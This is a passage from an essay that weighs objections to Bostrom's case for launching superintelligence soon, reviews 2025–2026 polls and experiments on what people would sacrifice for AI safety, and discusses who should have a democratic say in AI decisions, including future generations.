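Bostrom replies that he doesn't regard the view as correct on its own. He compares ethics to a parliament in which several theories hold seats, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. His earlier papers did the same for the view that counts all possible future people, which is even further from how governments behave. This is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the paper's wording, since the paper concludes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. A surgery patient risks only their own life, whereas someone who also wants humanity to survive could lose that too in a failed launch.

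A second group of objections concerns what people alive today want. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, the models don't accurately describe even what people want for themselves.

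Bostrom repeats that concern for children and concern for parents pull in opposite directions. He adds that most people already can't explain the technology they use, and that advanced AI might make the world easier to understand. He agrees that some people don't want the world to end, but says this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has not done. Leaving out this wish is the most serious omission, because the people who have it are alive today, and the value of F shows how much it could change the answer.

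Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to support launching superintelligence before anyone does it. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that analysing the tradeoffs can inform whoever decides. But nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery, so a healthy 25-year-old would have to face whatever risk a dying 80-year-old was willing to take.

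## Public support for AI safety measures that cost something

Jones and Bostrom both have to assume how people weigh their own safety against higher incomes or longer lives. Pollsters can ask people directly, and they usually find majorities for slower AI development and stricter rules. How informative these majorities are depends on what respondents are told they would give up. Many pollsters mention no sacrifice, so respondents can favor safety without giving anything up. Others mention a general sacrifice, such as falling behind China. Pollsters could also mention a specific one, such as $300 a year in extra tax or a two-year wait for a cancer drug.

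### Questions that name no cost

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% considered it too fast and 8% too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to consider it too fast (76% compared with 54%).

The same poll asked what the government should aim for. About 8 in 10 respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same of protecting workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation. Respondents could give every goal a high rating, and at least 3 in 10 must have rated both human control and innovation highly. Their answers don't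 show which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative. But "slow" could mean a few more months of testing or a decade's delay, so people who agree that AI should slow down may disagree about how much delay they would accept.

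Party loyalty doesn't explain the support for regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Yet in August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, so some Republicans must have been confident in AI and still wanted strict rules.

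### How the alternative changes the answer

Some of the most striking results come from organisations with a stake in the debate. The Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, also commissions surveys. In October 2025, it reported that nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

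The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. The institute conducts polls to inform policymakers, and the report's title states its conclusion. But the survey is unusually useful because it asked respondents to compare the same policy with different alternatives. One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. Another was mandatory standards, including safeguards against AI evading human control or helping to make biological weapons.

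| Policy | Alternative | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it (AI Policy Institute) | Disagreeing with the statement | 82% |
| Immediate pause until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute) | Not supporting the pause | Just under two thirds |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory standards | 21% |

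All four rows describe a policy of waiting until AI is safe, yet support ranges from about four in five to one in five. The policies aren't identical, since someone could accept systems a little better than today's and still object to AI smarter than humans. But the last two rows concern the same ban and the same voters. About two thirds of the ban's supporters must have preferred it only because the alternative was no rules.

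The institute found the same pattern when it asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Given a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no special rules for AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative included safety requirements and retraining for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%.

The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection. But as it describes the main question, the alternative to mandatory standards was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. That is not the strongest case for light regulation, because opponents of regulation usually warn of lost medical discoveries or an advantage for China. The 78% who chose mandatory standards showed that they want some rules, but their answer doesn't tell us whether they would give anything up for them.

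### Falling behind China

Pollsters who do name a cost often choose the one politicians talk about most, which is falling behind China. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to managing AI's potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) presents this as broad support for caution. But the question mentions China only as a reason for speed, so respondents had to work out for themselves that caution might mean losing the lead. The wording also favours caution because few people would say they are against being careful.

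In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the American lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though Democrats and independents supported it more strongly. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also supported stricter rules, even if they made American companies less competitive.

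A majority in that earlier survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress, so voters were choosing between two things they valued. But because of the word "potentially", respondents could hope that the loss would never happen. It would also be a loss to the country, and voters may not expect it to affect their own lives. In the September 2026 poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China highly important, and a person who doesn't mind losing the lead gives up nothing by choosing safety.

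Another difficulty is that some people want to stay ahead of China for the sake of safety. They may believe that a Chinese company would take greater risks with a powerful system than an American company would. A voter who believes this could reject stricter rules while caring as much about an AI catastrophe as voters who accept them.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied a broader conflict between safety and innovation using a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe each option by several features, vary the features at random, and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

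Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features:

- The aim was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

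If a respondent prefers an international safety proposal written by technology firms to a national innovation proposal written by the government, we can't tell from that choice alone whether safety or the international level attracted them. But the experiment produced about 128,000 choices, and safety and innovation proposals were equally likely to have each of the other features. If respondents chose safety proposals more often overall, the aim itself must have made the difference.

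Respondents chose proposals with a safety aim about 56% of the time and proposals with an innovation aim about 44% of the time. They also slightly preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but these two features mattered only about a quarter as much as the aim. Respondents therefore tended to prefer a safety proposal even when its other features were the less popular ones.

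The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not influence the choice. The whole gap comes from the other 57% of pairs, and dividing 12 by 0.57 gives a gap of about 21 points among them. This means that when people had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about 61% of the time. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 8 in 10 who wanted a "careful approach" in the Fox News poll. Inattention may explain some of the difference, since about 39% of the people comparing proposals failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

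The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072), although it was statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that correct for the make-up of the sample. They suggest that people in China and India may care more about technology-driven growth.

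The Chinese results show why it matters whether a question involves a trade-off. Before the experiment, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. China had the highest average of the seven countries, at 5.59, compared with 5.40 in the United States and 4.77 in India. Because people can want the government to regulate AI in order to promote it, these ratings alone don't show that the Chinese public was the most cautious.

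Within countries, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, favoured safety more strongly. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Politicians and company managers mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much other people want safety.

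Trust in government made no clear difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. It did matter in the earlier studies of pension reform and policies for later generations, perhaps because those policies involved a sacrifice now for a benefit that a government promised later. Agreeing in general that AI needs regulation involves no such sacrifice. Trust might matter for AI too if people were asked about regulation that did.

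The experiment didn't test what people would give up to prevent extinction. The introductory texts described benefits such as higher productivity, more efficient policing and an advantage in battle, alongside harms such as lost jobs and surveillance. The experiment did not cover medical progress, the benefit that matters most in Bostrom's case for speed. The results show how often the word "safety" changed a choice, but not how much innovation anyone would sacrifice for safety.

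### A survey with a real price

None of these results show how support falls as the personal cost rises. Without that information, we can't judge whether voters would accept the budgets Jones and others calculate, such as 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $8,500 per American in total. A majority could support "stricter rules" whether most people would pay $20,000 each or refuse to pay $20.

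Researchers could measure this support fairly easily by naming personal costs, as the Swedish climate survey did. A survey on AI could describe a law that lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years by 0.1 percentage points. It would tell each respondent that the law comes with a one-off tax on their household, set at random between $20 and $5,000. The tax at which half of respondents vote for the law would be the median willingness to pay.

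The researchers could separate people's fear for themselves from their concern for humanity by adapting Parfit's comparison. They could ask how much respondents would pay to prevent AI from killing everyone, and how much they would pay to prevent it from killing 99% of people if the survivors were certain to rebuild. A respondent's own danger is almost the same in both cases, so any large difference between the two amounts must reflect the value they place on humanity's survival.

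Suppose the median respondent would pay $1,000 to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and $800 for the same reduction in the risk of the smaller catastrophe. The extra $200 implies that they value humanity's future at $200,000. By the same calculation, they value the lives at stake at $800,000. If the $800 reflects only their own life and they have 40 years left, humanity's survival is worth as much to them as about 10 more years of life. In the earlier version of Bostrom's model that includes concern for humanity, a concern of that size would barely change the best time to launch superintelligence.

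If the same person would pay $28,000 more to prevent extinction than to prevent the smaller catastrophe, humanity's survival would be worth 1,400 years of life, which would nearly double the best wait. Many households couldn't afford that, whatever they believed. A second set of questions should therefore ask whether people would accept the law if it delayed new treatments for cancer and dementia by one, five or fifteen years. Respondents with a serious illness would be especially important, since they could die as a result of the delay.

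The survey would also need some checks:

- A separate group should see a law that lowers the risk by 1 point instead of 0.1. If they offer the same amount, people are expressing approval of safety rather than paying for a particular reduction in risk. This is a serious danger, since people in the earlier studies of uncertain rescues largely ignored whether they were saving one life or ten.
- Respondents should say whether they believe the law would work and whether other countries would follow it. Otherwise, a refusal to pay could reflect doubt as much as indifference.
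- Some should vote with real money. A group of 1,000 people could decide by majority whether everyone's $10 bonus goes to AI safety research. The sum is small, but the vote would bind the whole group, as in the game in which players preserved a resource for later groups.

### Jobs, children and extinction

People who support AI regulation may have different worries. A clerk who fears losing her job may vote for limits on office automation and see no reason to pay for tests of whether an AI system can escape human control. Someone who fears extinction may have the opposite priorities, yet both would tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

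The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied worries about AI in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms.

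That is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. It doesn't show that such talk makes anyone willing to give anything up for prevention, because people can worry about another risk without making it their top priority.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which worries might move people to act. The researchers wrote 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans several random sets of four messages and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to act, and which least likely, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest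 overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and the lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which does research for that purpose. This doesn't obviously bias the ranking, because they take the danger of extinction seriously and still found that it made a poor slogan. But each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can lower a whole theme's average. They found that this happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist lowered the average considerably.

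The method also shows only how the messages compare. If all 18 made people want to act, one theme would still come last. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore produce fewer votes than the scores suggest.

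A much longer presentation of the danger did change minds at the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70% after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, and 93% already considered the risk a global priority, so their responses can't show how the general public would react. But they suggest that people's reaction to a single sentence about extinction is a poor guide to how they would respond to a full argument.

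Campaigners might not need to persuade people of the risk of extinction if other worries lead to the same laws. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots harming children could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that it could equally lead to age limits on chatbots instead. A parent who would gladly accept an age limit may not accept a greater sacrifice, such as a five-year delay to more capable AI.

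### Before and after September 2026

The message test took place in 2025, almost a year before attention to AI risk rose in September 2026, so people might now give extinction more weight than they did then. According to Ortutay and Sanders, by that September even leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted one because of competition with China.

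The available polls don't show a sudden change in the demand for caution. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held that view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, against 64% in an AP-NORC poll in late September. The polls came from different pollsters, so the drop isn't evidence that people became less worried. Opinion barely changed when Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the same question, with 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier.

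Fear of losing control of AI was also common before September. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 84% agreed that the risk was serious and that Congress should address it. This is weak evidence, because respondents only had to agree with a statement the sponsor had written. Still, the September finding that Americans rate human control as highly as protecting workers makes it hard to argue that they care only about jobs. It doesn't overturn the message test, because people can give two goals top ratings and still prefer one. Repeating that test now would show whether the order has changed.

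Jobs remain a large part of people's worry about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to gain more power for themselves.

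But young people are the least worried about AI in general, and they should be the most worried if people's main motive were fear for their own jobs. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over, most of whom no longer work. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulation increased with age and did not depend on occupation.

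This pattern also doesn't fit Bostrom's model well, since in that model older people should want superintelligence sooner. Older people may not have considered what they could gain, because these questions didn't mention cures. But 71% of Americans in the May CBS poll thought AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, so most have at least heard of the possibility. Alternatively, older people may be thinking of their families. In the message test, people aged 65 or over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Asking older people whether they would accept a greater danger to their grandchildren in exchange for a cure would show how they balance the two.

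### The part played by concern for future generations

Among these studies, a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland comes closest to linking concern for later generations with support for AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted the respondents into 20 groups with similar attitudes, including one they call the World Guardians. Members of this group were almost twice as likely as the average respondent to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations, although they considered their own jobs fairly safe. Sixty percent of them said there was too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

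This correlation is weak evidence that concern for the future leads people to support regulation. World Guardians were also older, richer, more socially progressive and more distrustful of AI developers, and any of these traits could explain their views on regulation. The researchers singled out the group partly because its members were more concerned about AI and more willing to take political action, so a link with support for regulation is less surprising. Worrying that AI will harm future generations also depends on beliefs about AI, not just concern for those generations. Someone who cares about them just as much but expects AI to benefit them greatly would give the opposite answer.

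The better evidence comes from climate research, where the exercise about descendants slightly raised Swedes' support for costly policies, while letters from the future did not detectably change American parents' support. The effect for AI could be smaller or larger. An AI catastrophe threatens today's adults more directly, so many would support prevention for their own sake, and concern for later generations would change fewer votes. But that concern could also be stronger, because extinction would take everything from later generations and a hotter climate would take only part.

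Researchers could test this directly at little expense by repeating the seven-country experiment and adding the questionnaire that identifies the time-impartial minority. In an American sample of about 2,000, roughly 400 people should qualify. If those people chose safety over innovation no more often than everyone else, concern for the distant future would have little to do with support for AI safety, at least for that general tradeoff.

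Even if they did choose it more often, some other trait might be responsible. The researchers could then randomly assign half of the sample to read the extinction study's short reminder about humanity's long-term future before seeing a law with a personal price. If the reminder made people willing to pay more, the difference would show how much briefly thinking about future generations adds to the price voters would accept.

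## Whose interests count in democratic decisions about AI

Elections and polls about AI count living adults, usually in one country. But foreigners, children and people not yet born also have a lot at stake. Suppose the United States held a national vote on a five-year ban on training any AI system more capable than today's. If someone proposed letting 16-year-olds take part, Americans could vote on that proposal too, but they would first have to decide whether 16-year-olds could vote on it.

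A vote cannot settle who may vote, which philosophers call the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, points out that a group can follow a perfectly democratic method and still be the wrong group to decide. The political theorist F. G. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve this problem. Arrhenius replies, as Tännsjö reports in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, that democratic theory can state an ideal of who should take part, and that a country can come close to that ideal or fall short of it however its borders arose.

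### Being affected and being bound

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Goodin defended a very broad version in 2007 and restates it in *Democratically Binding* (2011). This version includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect.

Goodin counts everyone whom any option could affect, which avoids defining the group in a circular way. Whether the American vote affects a patient in Kenya depends partly on the options. A choice between a pause and a programme to share new medicines abroad affects her more directly than a choice between two American tax rates. But somebody has to choose the options, and who may do so depends on who belongs to the group. For most decisions, Goodin's rule includes nearly everyone alive. He concludes that, ideally, everyone in the world would vote on everything, though he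 accepts that this may be impossible or even undesirable in the world as it is.

He adds that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. This is roughly right if they do vote at random. Among a million such voters, the gap between yes and no votes would typically be about 1,000, enough to change only a very close result. But people with no stake may instead vote out of party loyalty or prejudice. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's version of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it can no longer show where one democratic group should end and another begin.

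The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey the rules. Andrić (2020) argues in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* that this can mean everyone whom the law binds or everyone whom the state coerces, and that neither reading picks out the right people. Valentini (2024) gives counterexamples in *Who Should Decide?*: pupils must obey a teacher but have no right to help set the exam, and the police may keep an intruder out of a flat without giving the intruder a say.

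| Group | Everyone affected counts | Everyone who must obey counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adults abroad | Included | Mostly excluded, unless the ban also covers work done abroad |
| Children in the United States | Included | Included |
| People born after the pause ends | Included, if the decision can be said to affect them | Excluded, unless the ban becomes permanent |

The two principles can diverge widely, as they do for the Kenyan patient. She doesn't have to obey the American ban, but an AI catastrophe or a delayed cure could kill her. Valentini compares two votes from 2016 in which she, an Italian living in Britain, had no say. She thought the American presidential election would affect her more than the Brexit referendum, yet her exclusion from the referendum seemed the greater wrong. She argues this is because Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, and because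 they had moved there relying on rights the referendum put at risk.

Valentini concludes that no single principle settles who should decide, but she thinks decision-makers should usually consider the interests of the people they affect. Americans might therefore owe it to the Kenyan patient to consider her interests, but not to give her a vote. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that who belongs to the deciding group has to be settled together with where its decisions apply and what they cover. For example, an international body with power over only the most dangerous AI systems might answer to a much wider public than a national parliament does.

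Children count on both principles, but democracies rely on parents to represent their interests. Goodin thinks this works tolerably well, because parents usually know and love their children. He mentions proposals to give parents extra votes, and suspects that grandparents would be less biased. On AI, grandparents might be more biased, because in Bostrom's model older people should want superintelligence sooner, and they would have to set aside that strong interest to vote on a grandchild's behalf.

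Relying on families to guard their descendants' interests does not work over longer periods. Goodin doubts that anyone can feel specially responsible for a descendant ten generations away, because that descendant will have a great many other ancestors alive today. He therefore looks to public law to protect later generations.

### Four views of what the living owe the unborn

On the narrowest view, a democracy should count only living citizens, and only their interests in their own lives. The best argument for this is equality. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a scarce new drug, and Ann has five friends who want her to have it while Bob has none. If officials count wishes about other people, six people's wishes favour Ann and only one person's favour Bob. Officials would also have to count the wishes of people who want their neighbours to do badly. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to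 counting preferences about other people for reasons like these. But many citizens want humanity to continue, and may care about this as much as about anything in their own lives. A government that ignored this wish would treat them as more selfish than they are. It also couldn't stop them from acting on the wish in a secret ballot.

A broader view also counts only living citizens, but includes their concern for others. Shulman and Thornley's proposal fits this view, because it would fund protection for later generations only up to the amount that citizens are willing to pay. The view's great advantage is that it relies only on the preferences of people who can speak, vote and change their minds, so no official has to guess what people will want in 2300. But the unborn then depend entirely on the goodwill of the living. Before women could vote, elections took account of their interests only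 as far as men cared about them. Few people now think that was enough, even though women, unlike the unborn, could campaign for the vote.

Goodin wants officials to have a duty to future people whether or not voters care about them. He argues that the all-affected principle is about including interests, and that a guardian can protect the interests of someone who cannot vote, as a trustee does for a child who inherits money. The law would set out what the state must and must not do, and a commissioner could complain when the state broke those rules. Goodin thinks democracy requires this protection, so a majority that refuses it is acting undemocratically. But a duty to weigh future interests requires very little unless the law specifies how much weight they get. An agency that discounts harms by 7% a year can truthfully report that it considered people a century from now, although it gave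 them almost no weight. Officials could also defend opposite AI policies as good for the same future people, since a pause might save them from extinction while faster progress might make them richer.

Others would give future people representatives with votes or vetoes. Tännsjö cites Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, who in 1983 proposed reserving seats in parliament for future people, and Andrew Dobson, who took up the idea in 1996. A majority can ignore a commissioner's advice, but it must bargain with members whose votes it needs. Tännsjö objects that such members wouldn't really represent anyone, because the unborn could never hold them to account. Living people would choose them, and some of the living would in effect get extra influence. In a parliament of 100 with ten reserved seats, a bill backed by all ten reserved members could pass with the support of only 41 of the 90 ordinary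 members.

In *Political Representation of Future Generations*, Zwarthoed (2018) asks how many representatives future generations should have. Allocating seats in proportion to numbers would be absurd, because if Bostrom's 10 million billion future people each counted as much as a living person, the living would get fewer than one seat in a million.

A veto seems more modest, and it would do only a limited amount for AI safety. It could stop a parliament from repealing a pause but couldn't impose one, and companies can build dangerous systems without any new law. It would be more useful in a country where companies needed a licence to train such systems and the veto covered those licences.

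### When the decision determines who will exist

Representing future people is difficult because today's policies affect who will be born, a problem Parfit made famous. A pause in AI development would change where engineers work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, and such differences would spread over generations. Parfit thought that three centuries after a major policy choice, a community might contain nobody who would have been born had the choice gone the other way.

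If the United States pauses AI development, a woman born in 2326 whose life is worth living can't complain that the pause made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. If the United States doesn't pause, somebody else will be alive in 2326 and won't be able to complain about that decision either, for the same reason. Tännsjö concludes that major political decisions don't affect distant future people in the ordinary sense of "affect", so the all-affected principle doesn't require anyone to represent them. He still thinks it would be wrong to leave them dangerous nuclear waste, but the reason can't be that it would make any particular person worse off.

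Extinction is the extreme case. A representative of the people who will actually exist would have nobody to represent if AI killed everyone, so the policy with the worst result would be the only one certain to draw no complaints from constituents.

Tännsjö considers representing everyone who might exist instead. Suppose policy A leads to 10 billion very happy people, and policy B to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If each person's representative had one vote, B would win. If votes were weighted by how much each person would gain from existing, say 80 units in A and 1 in B, A would win by 800 billion to 11 billion. But under the same weighting, a third policy that created a trillion people with lives barely worth living would beat A. Tännsjö, a utilitarian, accepts this result but knows that many people would not. AI makes the difficulty worse, because the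 possible populations could include enormous numbers of conscious AIs.

One reply is that later people will share interests, such as clean water, whoever they turn out to be. Tännsjö rejects this because none of them would have been better off under the other policy. Even so, the law can impose duties towards whoever fills a role. A ministry that let a school decay couldn't excuse itself by saying that a better building would have attracted different pupils. The analogy is imperfect because those other children would have existed anyway, and it has no bearing on whether there should be any later people.

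For such decisions, Tännsjö would treat democracy as a way to find the morally right answer instead of a way to add up interests. He appeals to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 voters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%.

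The survey by Schubert and colleagues suggests that, if Parfit's view of extinction is correct, a large British electorate would almost certainly get his question wrong without a reminder of the long-term consequences, and would have about an even chance of getting it right with one. Tännsjö's approach therefore depends on voters having thought about the distant future before they vote.

### Public support for legal protection

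The public is sympathetic to future people but unsure how much legal power to give them. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults to rate from 0 to 100 how much the law protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. They also asked whether each group includes any "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether the group should have the right to sue in at least some cases.

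| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| People abroad | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unborn people who will live within 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People who will live only after that | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| AI that can feel pleasure and pain | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |

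Respondents wanted the most protection for people living in their own country. They wanted about as much for people not yet born as for living foreigners, and only slightly less for people more than a century away. But they could give every group 100, so the ratings don't show whose protection they would reduce to protect another group more. They wanted much less protection for conscious AIs, which suggests that few Americans would let those AIs' representatives outvote humans.

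The low support for a right to sue is harder to explain. Like future generations, the environment would need someone to sue on its behalf, yet 61% would let it sue, and 67% would let corporations sue. Some respondents may have taken the question literally and thought that people who don't exist can't go to court. In *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, Fairbrother (2024) asked people in six countries about letting living people sue a government on behalf of later generations. This was among the more popular of ten proposals, though less so in the United States and Sweden.

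*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) surveyed 2,938 people in ten countries and found wide support for giving future people more legal protection and for letting at least some of them count as persons and bring lawsuits. Participants would also put future people's interests ahead of present people's in some lawmaking scenarios.

Legal scholars are sympathetic too. Harris's *Paper Summary* describes Martínez and Winter's survey of 516 of them, most of whom were at least somewhat liberal. More than two thirds thought existing law gave people living in the next 100 years some basis to sue, and more than half thought the same of people living later. Fewer thought the law could help protect the long-term future from AI risks (56%) than from climate change (84%).

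*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, Verfassungsblog, 2022) calls such findings "a democratic mandate". That goes too far, because voters who say the law should do more for later generations haven't agreed to any particular sacrifice. The article also doesn't mention that only a minority of Americans supported a right to sue.

Fairbrother's respondents also tended to like proposals that leave living people in charge. A council of experts that could only analyse and recommend was the favourite in five of the six countries. Requiring parliament to debate the effects of new laws on future generations and reserving seats for members under 35 were also popular. Lowering the voting age to 15 was unpopular everywhere. Telling people that such institutions would probably mean paying more for the benefit of later generations made no detectable difference, but the message did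 not include an amount.

### Institutions that speak for the future

Several countries have created such bodies, but most have little power to compel anyone. A 2015 law in Wales requires public bodies to consider the long term and established a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what they do and recommend changes but can't overturn their decisions. The Welsh government also has little control over the companies that build the most advanced AI.

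Hungary's ombudsman for future generations began in 2008 as an independent commissioner and has been a deputy to the general human rights ombudsman since 2012. According to Fairbrother (2024), the ombudsman has a mandate to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and can obtain information and seek action from the Constitutional Court. These powers are greater than the Welsh commissioner's. However, a dangerous AI system would fall within the mandate only if it threatened the environment.

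Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 to review legislation and ended the post after one term. Goodin says a majority has no democratic right to abolish such an office, but in practice it can.

Governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations Summit of the Future in September 2024 (*Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*, 2024). The declaration is a political commitment without legal force, so it couldn't oblige any country to pause AI development. The Secretary-General had also proposed a special envoy for future generations.

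Constitutions can have more force. Between a third and two fifths of them mention future generations, depending on the count, mostly in connection with the environment or natural resources. According to Harris, even strong provisions go unenforced. Some court rulings are exceptions. In 1993, the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging on behalf of their own and later generations. *Defining Future Generations* cites a 2021 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court extended climate protection into the future.

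The German court relied on the future freedom of people already alive, and held that the unborn don't yet have fundamental rights. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, likewise argues that future generations can't hold rights now, because the category is too vague and indeterminate. That objection doesn't apply to young people who expect to be alive in 2090, so a lawsuit over AI would probably have a better chance with them as plaintiffs.

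### Acting on reasons that most citizens reject

Suppose a government pauses AI for the sake of people in the year 3000, and this delays a dementia drug by five years. If most citizens think people that far in the future should count for much less, they can object that the state is making them sacrifice for a moral view they don't share. By this argument, a government should not impose longtermist policies without the public's consent, even if longtermism is true.

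The complaint has force only if the policy depends on the reason that citizens reject. If most voters want a pause because they fear for their own lives, a pause gives them what they want, whatever their leaders think about the far future. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) say in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that conflicts between longtermism and political values become less obvious on closer inspection. The surveys partly support this, because majorities want the law to give future people some weight, but most people seem to reject letting that weight override nearly everything else.

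Defenders of stronger protection reply that rights and constitutions already bind majorities. Goodin argues that any reason for deciding things by vote is also a reason not to let a vote authorise genocide. He sees protecting people who can never vote as another such limit on majorities.

The comparison shows that majority power has limits, but it doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. The state can respect everyone's right not to be tortured at the same time, because it only has to refrain from torture. A duty to do the best for 10 million billion possible people could require almost any sacrifice from the living. Constitutional limits also get part of their authority from the public process that adopted them, and citizens can usually amend them. An official who imposes a pause out of private conviction has no such authority.

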